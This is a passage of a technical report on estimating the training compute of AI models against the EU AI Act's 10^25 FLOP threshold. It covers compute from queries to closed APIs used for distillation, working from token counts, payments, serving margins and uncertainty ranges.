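| Nikolić | Memory of famous texts | 19 dense and 16 mixture-of-experts models | Within twofold for dense models; bounds of 11–86% of true size for the others |
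| Ellis and colleagues | Token probabilities and response times | 32 open models | 53% on average above 3 billion parameters |

### Total size is not active size

Li, Nikolić, and Ellis and colleagues all try to estimate a model's total number of parameters, while the formula for query compute needs the number of active parameters. The two are the same for a dense model, but nobody outside the provider knows whether a closed model is dense.

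Tests of factual recall measure a mixture-of-experts model's total size because the model stores facts across all its experts. A question about a Welsh bridge and a question about a Japanese chemist may draw on different experts, and a long test draws on most of them. Across 41 open mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active size explained 41%.

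A model's total parameter count can be much larger than its active parameter count. Some developers put both numbers in the model's name. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. The table shows how using the wrong number changes an estimate for 3 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute from active size | Compute from total size |
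|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 300 billion | 47 billion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

The total size is 6 to 27 times the active size in these models. If the developer in the worked case had bought its data from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and used the total size by mistake, it would have concluded that its model was over the European threshold. With the active size, the data would have added only about 1% of the threshold.

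A lower bound on a model's total size is especially easy to misuse because it looks cautious. Nikolić's bound of 111 billion parameters for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is correct for the total but more than six times the active size. An upper bound is safer, since a model can't have more active parameters than total parameters. If the developer could show that the API's model had fewer than about 267 billion parameters in total, the compute for the purchased data, estimated with the simple formula, would fall within the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of room, whatever the model's design.

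Response times might eventually help more than memory tests, because the time a chip needs to process a long prompt depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, which depends on the number of active parameters. But an outsider would also have to know how many chips share the work and how busy they are.

### The worked case from token counts

The worked case assumes that the API's model has 200 billion active parameters:

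2 × 200 billion × 3 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Some evidence supports the assumption. Li estimates that six closed models, including GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok-4, each have a little over 2 trillion total parameters, and in the open models above, between a sixth and a twenty-seventh of the parameters are active. If a tenth of 2 trillion parameters are active, that is 200 billion. A share between one in 25 and one in four would mean 80 billion to 500 billion active parameters, which gives 4.8 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

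The purchased data would push the developer over the threshold if the API's model has more than about 267 billion active parameters, and that figure falls within the range.

The range is also narrower than the evidence on size alone supports, because it takes the 2 trillion total as given. If Li's 3.2-fold error in the total is independent of the uncertainty about the active share, the range widens to roughly 45–880 billion active parameters, or 2.7 × 10^23 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can check the upper end against what it paid, since $21 million buys a limited amount of chip time. It can also ask the provider, which could give the number of operations per token without disclosing anything else about the model.

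### Converting Anthropic's exchange counts

Few companies publish how much they buy from closed APIs, and the best public evidence about distillation comes from a seller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of Claude models. It reported more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, but did not give the number of tokens.

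Converting these counts into compute requires assuming the length of an exchange and the size of the model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, assumed 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150–400 billion tokens, nearly all of them from Moonshot and MiniMax. The table uses the same lengths and assumes 200 billion active parameters, as in the worked case. Anthropic has not published the size of any Claude model.

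| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 6 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 to 3.4 × 10^22 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 5.2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 |

All three together come to less than 2% of the European threshold. Assuming 500 billion active parameters raises the upper figure to only about 4%. DeepSeek's share is less than a thousandth of the compute for the main run of DeepSeek-V3. The token counts are more impressive as training data. Lambert points out that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens to teach it how to respond, so MiniMax may have collected several times as much.

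Anthropic reported much higher figures in September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. On the same assumptions, those exchanges come to 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of the purchase in the worked case. The report also counted more than 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the figure Anthropic gave in February.

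### What a count of exchanges leaves open

The length of an exchange is the largest unknown in these conversions. Much of the activity Anthropic described in February involved agents writing code, whose exchanges can include a long history of earlier steps. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 100,000 tokens, they would total 1.3 trillion tokens and 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the highest figure in the table. If 95% of those tokens came from a cache, the simple formula would give 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, half the lowest figure, though comparing new tokens with the cached ones would add to it. Anthropic has the data to tell which estimate is closer, but an outsider who knows only the number of exchanges can't.

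The count also includes work that did not produce training text. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu (Z.ai) and judged that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Zhipu used others to grade a different model's answers. The compute for cleaning and grading seems to count under the European rules if the results went into training.

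According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers. Only the exchanges that Moonshot saved and trained on contributed to a model, but a count doesn't distinguish them from exchanges that only served a customer.

A provider can only count what it detects, and the total depends on the period it chooses. Before its September report, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The later count of 151 million covers a longer, partly overlapping period. The average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day to about 1.6 million, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from more use by Alibaba and how much from better detection by Anthropic.

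Developers can also buy from several providers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a security advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude among the models that six Chinese companies distilled. It gives the total only as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", which is too vague to convert into compute. Developers can also obtain a model's outputs without querying it themselves. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A count of SenseTime's own queries would miss the compute used to generate those conversations.

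## Estimating the compute behind closed-API queries from what was paid

The developer in the worked case can also estimate the compute behind its API queries without guessing the size of the provider's model. Part of what it paid covered chip time, and chip time converts into operations:

C ≈ payment × S ÷ R × 3,600 × H × U

S is the serving share, the fraction of revenue that the provider spends on answering customers' requests. It equals 100% minus the gross margin. R is the price the provider pays for a chip-hour, and H and U are the chip's peak speed and utilisation, as in the hardware method for a training run.

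Assume a serving share of 15%, a price of $2.50 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation:

$21 million × 15% ÷ $2.50 = 1.26 million chip-hours

1.26 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 30% ≈ 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP

That fits within the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP that the training run left below the European threshold. If the provider made no margin, the same bill would have paid for about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times as much. The purchase pushes the total over the threshold if more than about 18% of the bill went to serving the queries.

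| Link in the chain | Value in the worked case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $21 million | Documented in the developer's invoices |
| Serving share | 15% | Guess, borrowed from one company's average |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.50 | Guess, informed by rental prices |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | Documented for the H100, but the provider may use other chips |
| Utilisation | 30% | Guess |

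A provider may not have a single price per chip-hour. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This compute "currently costs significantly more" than what the company buys on multi-year contracts, according to its share filing. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware found no breakdown between them in the filing. An estimator who uses the H100 as a stand-in should take both the price and the peak speed from the H100, because the result depends on the number of operations per dollar.

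### How much of each dollar pays for serving

Anthropic's October 2026 filing is the best evidence on margins. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and had $16.29 billion in revenue, so serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier.

The figures DeepSeek published in February 2025 for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models appear to agree. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* puts the cost at $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour, and the revenue at $562,027 if DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's prices. DeepSeek reported this as a cost-profit margin (profit divided by cost) of 545%. The equivalent gross margin (profit divided by revenue) is 84.5%, which makes the serving share 15.5%.

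DeepSeek never earned that revenue. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported the company's warning that its actual revenue was significantly lower. DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and discounted prices at night. Serving costs were therefore more than 15.5% of its actual revenue, and the match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence.

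Other figures for the cost of serving are much higher. Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so the company spent $1.94 on serving for every dollar it earned. Epoch AI cites a reported margin of 40% for 2025. *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026), from CodeSOTA, a website that tracks AI prices, cites a reported 33% for OpenAI in the same year. Before Anthropic filed, the data firm PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that Anthropic's margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026.

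| Evidence | Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Compute estimate for the $21 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, press report | $1.94 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025, filing | $0.88 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI, 2025, press report | $0.67 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Anthropic, 2025, press report | $0.60 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's estimate | $0.56 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
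| DeepSeek, February 2025, theoretical | $0.155 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, filing | $0.15 | 1.35 × 10^24 |

The 2024 row shows that assuming no margin does not give an upper limit on compute, since a provider can sell below cost. Even a careful outside estimate can be far off. A developer using PitchBook's estimate in the summer of 2026 would have put its query compute nearly four times higher than the filing suggests.

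The 15-cent figure also depends on Anthropic's accounting. Its cost of revenue excludes model development, as the company-finance newsletter OnlyCFO points out in *Anthropic's S-1*. That suits a developer following the European rules, which exclude the teacher's training. Cost of revenue also excludes fees to cloud companies that resell Claude. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after those fees and marketing. An estimator who treated the other 34 cents as serving cost would more than double the compute estimate. Anthropic also decides how to divide a shared pool of chips between serving and research. If it had assigned another tenth of its $8.95 billion compute bill to serving, the figure would have been 20 cents, enough to put the worked case over the threshold.

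### Why a company's average misleads for one model

A company-wide margin averages over models with very different prices. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so a token takes the same number of operations on either. LMSYS, a research group that develops open-source software for running models, served DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for V3. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million for R1's output, so the same serving cost was only about 9% of R1's price. A customer who assumed that serving took the same share of both prices would estimate about half as much compute per token for V3 as for R1.

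Price cuts cause the same error over time. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The same bill then bought five times as many tokens. If serving had cost OpenAI 15% of the old price and its costs had stayed the same, serving would have cost 75% of the new price. A developer that kept assuming 15% would have underestimated its compute by a factor of five.

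Companies charge different prices to run the same model. Aaron Scher's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, compares the prices of companies that host open models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cheapest host charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. For Llama 3.1 405B, prices ranged from $0.90 to $9.50. Scher suggests several reasons, including differences in speed, reliability, hardware and software, and customers who stay with a cloud company they already use. Since all the hosts run the same model, most of the tenfold spread in price reflects something other than the number of operations.

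Closed models have no rival hosts to push the price towards cost. Scher thinks OpenAI sold the original GPT-4 at between one and ten times the cost of running it. In June 2026, Semafor's *AI price war begins* put the price per token of Anthropic's Fable at roughly 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4. If the same share of each price went to serving, estimating compute from payment would give Fable roughly 50 times the compute per token, but part of the price gap is probably margin.

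The average is also out of date by the time it appears. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO. The 15-cent figure for the first half of the year mostly reflects earlier models.

### Discounts, subscriptions and free credits

The provider's average covers customers who pay very different amounts for the same token. CodeSOTA lists a 50% discount for batch jobs, where customers submit requests in bulk and collect the results later. The discount halves the bill but not the number of operations, so an estimate based on the bill also halves. If serving costs 15% of the full price, it costs up to 30% of the discounted price, and perhaps a little less because a provider can run batch jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle.

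Subscriptions distort the figure much more. SemiAnalysis bought every tier of Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans and ran coding tasks until it hit the usage limits. According to CodeSOTA, a $200 plan gave up to $8,000 of usage at API prices from Anthropic and up to $14,000 from OpenAI, and across all tiers the plans gave 20 to 70 times their price. If the developer in the worked case had generated its data through such plans, it might have paid $300,000 to $1 million instead of $21 million. Applying 15% to that payment would give 1.9 × 10^22 to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the same 3 trillion tokens.

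CodeSOTA infers from the test that API margins are at least 95%. That follows only if the companies break even on their heaviest subscribers, and they may well lose money on them. But the test does suggest that a dollar of API revenue costs less to serve than the company's average dollar of revenue. For example, a company might earn 80% of its revenue from its API and 20% from subscriptions, and spend 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving overall. If subscriptions cost 35 cents per dollar to serve, the API costs 10 cents. In the worked case, that would lower the estimate to 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

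Usage covered by free credits may appear on an invoice as zero. Scher notes that Google gives cloud credits to many customers and offers some models free. The safest course is to value all usage at the provider's list price on the day of use, before any discount or credit, and apply the serving share to that total. The developer then needs token counts, because the payment alone is not enough.

### How busy chips are when they generate text

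The utilisation figures for training runs do not apply to serving, because chips that generate replies spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In Erdil's simple case, a dense model on one H100, utilisation falls in proportion to batch size below about 295 requests, so the 30% utilisation in the worked case requires a batch of about 90 requests. A provider can fill its batches only if enough customers send requests at the same time. Answering as fast as possible lowers utilisation further, to about a third of the peak even with full batches.

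Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches to keep chips busy. Each request uses different experts, so a large batch may require the chips to read nearly all the parameters while doing arithmetic with only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes this for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By Erdil's simple formula, a chip that had to read all 671 billion would need a batch of about 5,300 requests to stay as busy as it would with a batch of 295 on a dense model.

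DeepSeek reported that its service used an average of 1,814 H800 chips on one day. The service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them read from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Excluding the cached tokens leaves about 434 billion, which required about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP at two operations per active parameter for each token. The chips could have performed 1.55 × 10^23 FLOP that day at their 16-bit peak, so their utilisation was about 21%.

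LMSYS used separate servers, each with eight H100s, for reading prompts and writing replies. Each reading server processed 52,300 tokens per second, and each writing server produced 22,300. With the same count of operations per token, the reading servers ran at 49% of their peak and the writing servers at 21%. In the worked case, which has two tokens read for each one written, the average is about 34% of peak. That supports the assumed 30%, although LMSYS measured fully loaded servers, and a commercial service has quiet hours.

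Scher's lowest prices offer another check. If the cheapest hosts break even, their price for a model of known size shows how many operations a dollar of serving cost can buy. The table applies these rates to the $3.15 million that the worked case allots to serving.

| Evidence | FLOP per dollar of serving cost | Compute for $3.15 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | 3.7 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
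| Worked case: $2.50 an hour, 30% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^17 | 1.35 × 10^24 |
| Cheapest host, Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Cheapest host, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.0 × 10^17 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The two Llama models are dense, which makes them easier to serve efficiently, and Scher warns that the cheapest hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers. Still, a provider as efficient as these hosts would have used enough compute to put the developer over the threshold, even if it made an 85% margin.

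### The worked case from the payment

The estimate from the payment is 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, 12% more than the 1.2 × 10^24 from the token count. This small gap understates the uncertainty. The token-based estimate assumes 200 billion active parameters, and the payment-based estimate assumes a serving share, chip price and utilisation. A plausible change to any one of those last three would move the payment-based estimate by much more than 12%.

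| Assumption changed | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serving share of 10% or 30% | 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 15% or 50% | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Chip price of $3 or $2 an hour | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| All three together | 3.7 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

The agreement between the two estimates does show that the assumptions are compatible. A provider could serve a model with 200 billion active parameters at these prices and earn roughly the margin that Anthropic reported. If the payment had implied ten times the compute, at least one assumption would have been badly wrong. But a model half the size, sold at twice the markup, would be equally consistent with the payment. Both estimates also start from the same purchase, so if the developer had left out one of its API accounts, both would be too low by the same proportion and would still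 agree.

The payment is more useful for ruling out very large models. At $2.50 an hour and 30% utilisation, $21 million would cover 3 trillion tokens from a model with at most 1.5 trillion active parameters if the provider took no margin. A model with 880 billion active parameters, the upper end of the range from token counts, would cost the provider 59 cents of each dollar to serve, leaving a 41% margin. Anthropic's reported margin for 2025 was about that low, so the payment does not rule out such a model, but a provider with the higher margins of 2026 would be unlikely to sell it at this price.

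CodeSOTA's estimates of serving cost would do little to narrow the range further. Its simulation gives a median of $2.41 per million output tokens and $0.14 per million input tokens. At those rates, the serving cost comes to about 13% of the $21 million. But the simulation starts from a guess that leading Western models use 1.5 to 10 times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3, so converting its costs back into operations would largely reproduce that guess.

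The $21 million spent on purchased data is about 55% of the developer's total spending if it rented the chips for its training run for $17 million, and 68% if it owned them at an amortised cost of $10 million. But the queries account for only about an eighth of the operations. The developer got about 5 × 10^17 FLOP of training per dollar of rented chip time and about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar paid to the API, mostly because of the provider's margin. A rule based on spending would therefore give the purchase far more weight than one based on compute.

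### Where the payment is the only evidence

Outsiders sometimes know what customers spent but not how many tokens they bought. Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue so far in 2026 came from companies that used its products in violation of its policies, and OnlyCFO interprets this as mainly distillation. That share of the first half's revenue alone is $0.8–1.1 billion. Under the worked case's assumptions, this would have bought 5 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, five to seven times the European threshold.

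This is at least 35 times the estimate for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The revenue came from an unknown number of companies, some of which may have used Claude for ordinary work such as writing software, while the exchange count covers one company over three months. A regulator can't use either number to determine how much compute went into any particular model.

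### Why an auditor should start from the invoice

An auditor checking the developer's estimate should begin with the invoice, because it is the only input that another company recorded for its own purposes. The provider issued it to get paid, both companies keep a copy, and the payment appears in the developer's bank records. The serving share, chip price and utilisation all depend on facts about the provider that neither the developer nor the auditor can inspect.

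An itemised invoice also lets the auditor check the token count. In the worked case, the reported tokens at the API's list prices come to exactly $21 million, which matches the bill. If the developer had reported only the 300 billion output tokens it kept for training, they would account for $10.5 million, half the bill. The invoice also shows the date and the model, which the auditor needs to choose a chip price and a serving share from the right period.

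If the provider later publishes the size of its model or its margin on API sales, the auditor can replace that assumption and recalculate from the same invoice. To make this possible, the developer should keep a record of the list prices, discounts and credits as well as the amount it paid. If it bought access through a cloud company, it should also ask for a breakdown by model, since the bill may otherwise combine API charges with those for other cloud services.

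## Combining the estimates and reporting them

The developer in the worked case has a firm figure for its own training run and a rough one for the queries it bought. The European threshold applies to the sum:

8.4 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^24 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 4% below 10^25. But the second number is based on the assumption that the API's model has 200 billion active parameters, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

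### Adding a firm figure to a rough one

The API's model plausibly has between 80 billion and 500 billion active parameters, so the queries took between 4.8 × 10^23 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the training run gives a total between 8.9 × 10^24 and 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate for the queries is more than six times the lowest, but the highest total is only 28% above the lowest because the training run makes up most of each total.

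The range includes the threshold, so the developer also needs to know how likely the total is to fall on each side of it.

### Errors of twofold or more

A developer can state a small error as a plus or minus, such as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP ± 5%. This stops working when the error is twofold or more. If an estimate of 200 billion parameters may be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, the range runs from 80 billion (120 billion below the estimate) to 500 billion (300 billion above it). A normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) centred on 200 billion, with a 5% chance of exceeding 500 billion, would also give a 14% chance of a negative parameter count, which is impossible.

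On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 80, 200 and 500 billion are evenly spaced. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution suits compute estimates because they multiply uncertain numbers, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Compilers of national greenhouse gas inventories face the same problem when they multiply an amount of activity by an uncertain emission factor. The IPCC's *Uncertainties* (2006), part of the UN climate panel's guidance on inventories, uses the log-normal distribution to calculate lopsided ranges.

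Assume, then, that the number of active parameters is log-normal, with a median of 200 billion and a 90% chance of lying between 80 billion and 500 billion. The middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

ln(500 ÷ 200) ÷ 1.645 = 0.916 ÷ 1.645 = 0.557

The total reaches 10^25 FLOP if the API's model has 267 billion active parameters. In standard deviations, the distance from the median to that size is

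ln(267 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.557 = 0.289 ÷ 0.557 = 0.52

About 30% of a bell curve lies more than 0.52 standard deviations above its centre, so the total has about a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold. This estimate depends on the developer's judgement about someone else's model.

| Median active parameters | 90% range | Chance that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 60–375 billion | 15% |
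| 200 billion | 80–500 billion | 30% |
| 200 billion | 45–880 billion | 37% |
| 300 billion | 120–750 billion | 58% |

The range in the third row covers both the unknown active share and the error in published estimates of closed models' total size. Widening the range adds only seven percentage points to the chance, while raising the median to 300 billion nearly doubles the chance. The developer should therefore focus on finding a better central estimate.

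Errors in the training-run figure matter too, although this part of the total is known well. A random error of 5% in either direction raises the chance of exceeding the threshold only slightly, from 30% to about 32%. An omission that always makes the figure too low is more serious. For sequences averaging 2,000 tokens, the simple formula leaves out about 4% of the training compute. This is about four-fifths of the 4 × 10^23 FLOP between the total and the threshold, and including it raises the chance of exceeding the threshold to about 45%. The worked case keeps the simple figure, but a real developer this close to the threshold should use the fuller formula.

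### Several uncertain inputs at once

The estimate from the payment has three uncertain inputs: the serving share, the provider's utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Setting all three to their extremes together gave 3.7 × 10^23 to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but three independent guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. The usual method, error propagation, squares the errors, adds them and takes the square root. Here the errors are logarithms. On the high side, the serving share could be 2 times the assumed value, utilisation 1.67 times, and the compute bought per dollar 1.25 times:

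√(0.69² + 0.51² + 0.22²) = 0.89

That is a factor of about 2.4, which gives a range of 5.9 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close to the range from the token count.

*Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), training material from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), teaches both error propagation and Monte Carlo simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for every input from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of totals above 10^25 is the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold.

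The GHG Management Institute, which trains people to compile greenhouse gas inventories, warns that simple propagation assumes normal distributions and ignores correlations between inputs. Using logarithms deals with the assumption of normality but not with the correlations. A provider that keeps its chips busy has lower costs, so high utilisation tends to go with a low serving share, and their effects on the estimate partly cancel. A simulation that included this correlation would probably give a somewhat narrower range.

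The developer could also average the estimates from the token count and the payment. Erben and colleagues suggest averaging hardware and architecture estimates of a training run, though they recommend the geometric mean in one place and the harmonic mean in another. Either mean of 1.2 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^24 is about 1.27 × 10^24, but the two means differ more when the estimates are far apart. For 1 and 4, the geometric mean is 2 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. The geometric mean is the better choice because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate, which favours the developer in a threshold test.

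### When a simple range is enough

Many developers can skip the probabilities, because a low and a high estimate are enough when both fall on the same side of the threshold. For example, if the training run had taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would stay below 10^25 even if the API's model had 880 billion active parameters. If the run had taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would be over the threshold whatever the size of the API's model.

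The ranges can be rough. The European Environment Agency's *Uncertainties* describes an exercise on greenhouse gas inventories in which changing a parameter's uncertainty range by a factor of three made little difference to the overall uncertainty. It concludes that choosing among values such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% is probably precise enough. An inventory adds up many sources, whereas most of the uncertainty in the worked case comes from one unknown. But the table above also supports using rough ranges, because the chance of exceeding the threshold changes slowly as the range widens.

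### The Commission's 30% tolerance

The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error relative to the reported estimate, and the provider uses its best judgement to decide whether it meets this margin. If the reported estimate is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure can be between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's range runs from 8% below its estimate to 19% above it, so the estimate is within the margin even though the figure for the queries could be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

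It qualifies because the queries are only an eighth of the total. If the uncertain part makes up a share s of the estimate and could be k times too low, the true total could exceed the estimate by

s × (k − 1)

With s at 12.5% and k at 2.5, this is 19%. If the queries were half the total, it would be 75%, and the developer could not honestly claim to be within the tolerance. With s at 12.5% but 880 billion active parameters, k is 4.4 and the total would be more than 40% above the estimate. The Commission doesn't specify how confident the provider must be, so a developer using the wider range would have to decide whether a 9% chance of breaching the tolerance is acceptable. It should record that decision with its other assumptions.

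### When the tolerance straddles the threshold

A 30% margin around any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP includes the threshold. The margin describes the accuracy of the estimate and doesn't change the legal threshold. A provider that estimates 1.05 × 10^25 can't decline to report it on the grounds that the true figure might be 8 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute, but it isn't asked to add 30% before making the comparison.

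On that reading, the developer in the worked case does not have to notify the Commission. But the guidelines also contain a looser test, under which a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The guidelines don't define that phrase, and while a 30% chance seems to fall short of it, a regulator could disagree. If the true total is over 10^25, the model counts as one with systemic risk from the moment it crossed the threshold, whatever the developer estimated. The Commission may fine a provider that broke its duty to notify.

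A formal notification would not suit this case, because it has to demonstrate that the model has met or will meet the threshold, and the developer's best estimate is below it. It would be more sensible for the developer to send the AI Office the estimate, the range and the method, and ask whether it agrees.

If better evidence puts the estimate above the threshold, the developer can notify the Commission and argue that its model is an exception. The Commission would consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with evidence of capability such as test scores, so a model that barely exceeds it and performs well below the leading models would have a reasonable case. But the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. This procedure remains in the Act as amended in July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The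 Act also lets the Commission set detailed calculation methods for providers' technical documentation, which could eventually limit developers' choice of method.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI accepts far larger errors in its database of models. It labels each entry "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", and each label stands for a 90% interval. The table applies these intervals and the Commission's tolerance to the worked case.

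| Standard | Error either way | Range around 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Estimates clearly on one side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 | Below 7.7 × 10^24 or above 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Confident | 3 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 | Below 3.3 × 10^24 or above 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 9.6 × 10^23 to 9.6 × 10^25 | Below 10^24 or above 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.1 × 10^23 to 3.0 × 10^26 | Below 3.2 × 10^23 or above 3.1 × 10^26 |

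Epoch AI uses these labels to study trends across many models, where a threefold error in one entry matters little. But a regulator could hardly use an outsider's "Confident" estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 to judge whether the model is over the European threshold.

The rules for assigning labels are more useful to a developer than the intervals. An estimate is "Confident" if the model's makers reported every input, or if the only guess is utilisation within the usual range. It is "Likely" if other details are missing. For example, MedBERT trained for a week on one V100 chip, but its makers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix circuits, which could change the result fourfold. An estimate is usually "Speculative" if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported facts, as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 does. By that rule, the developer's figure for its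 queries is speculative, although its assumed error of 2.5 times would fit the "Confident" interval. This mismatch suggests that the range of 80–500 billion may be too narrow.

### Estimates made before training

Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer can know that a model will meet it. They had little public information about how companies plan their runs, so they reasoned mostly from the fact that companies plan large investments carefully.

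| Stage | Time relative to training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before | Approximate model size, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough parameter count, amount of training data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration |
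| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Compute used |

Erben and colleagues choose the fourth stage, when the company commits its chips, as the moment of knowledge, but they date it inconsistently. They put it between a few days and two weeks before training in their table, typically one to three weeks before in their summary, and three to four weeks before in their recommendation. The difference affects the notification deadline. A developer that knows three weeks ahead must notify at least a week before training starts, while one that knows three days ahead can notify 11 days into the run. In the worked case, where training takes about four weeks, the run would then be more than a third complete.

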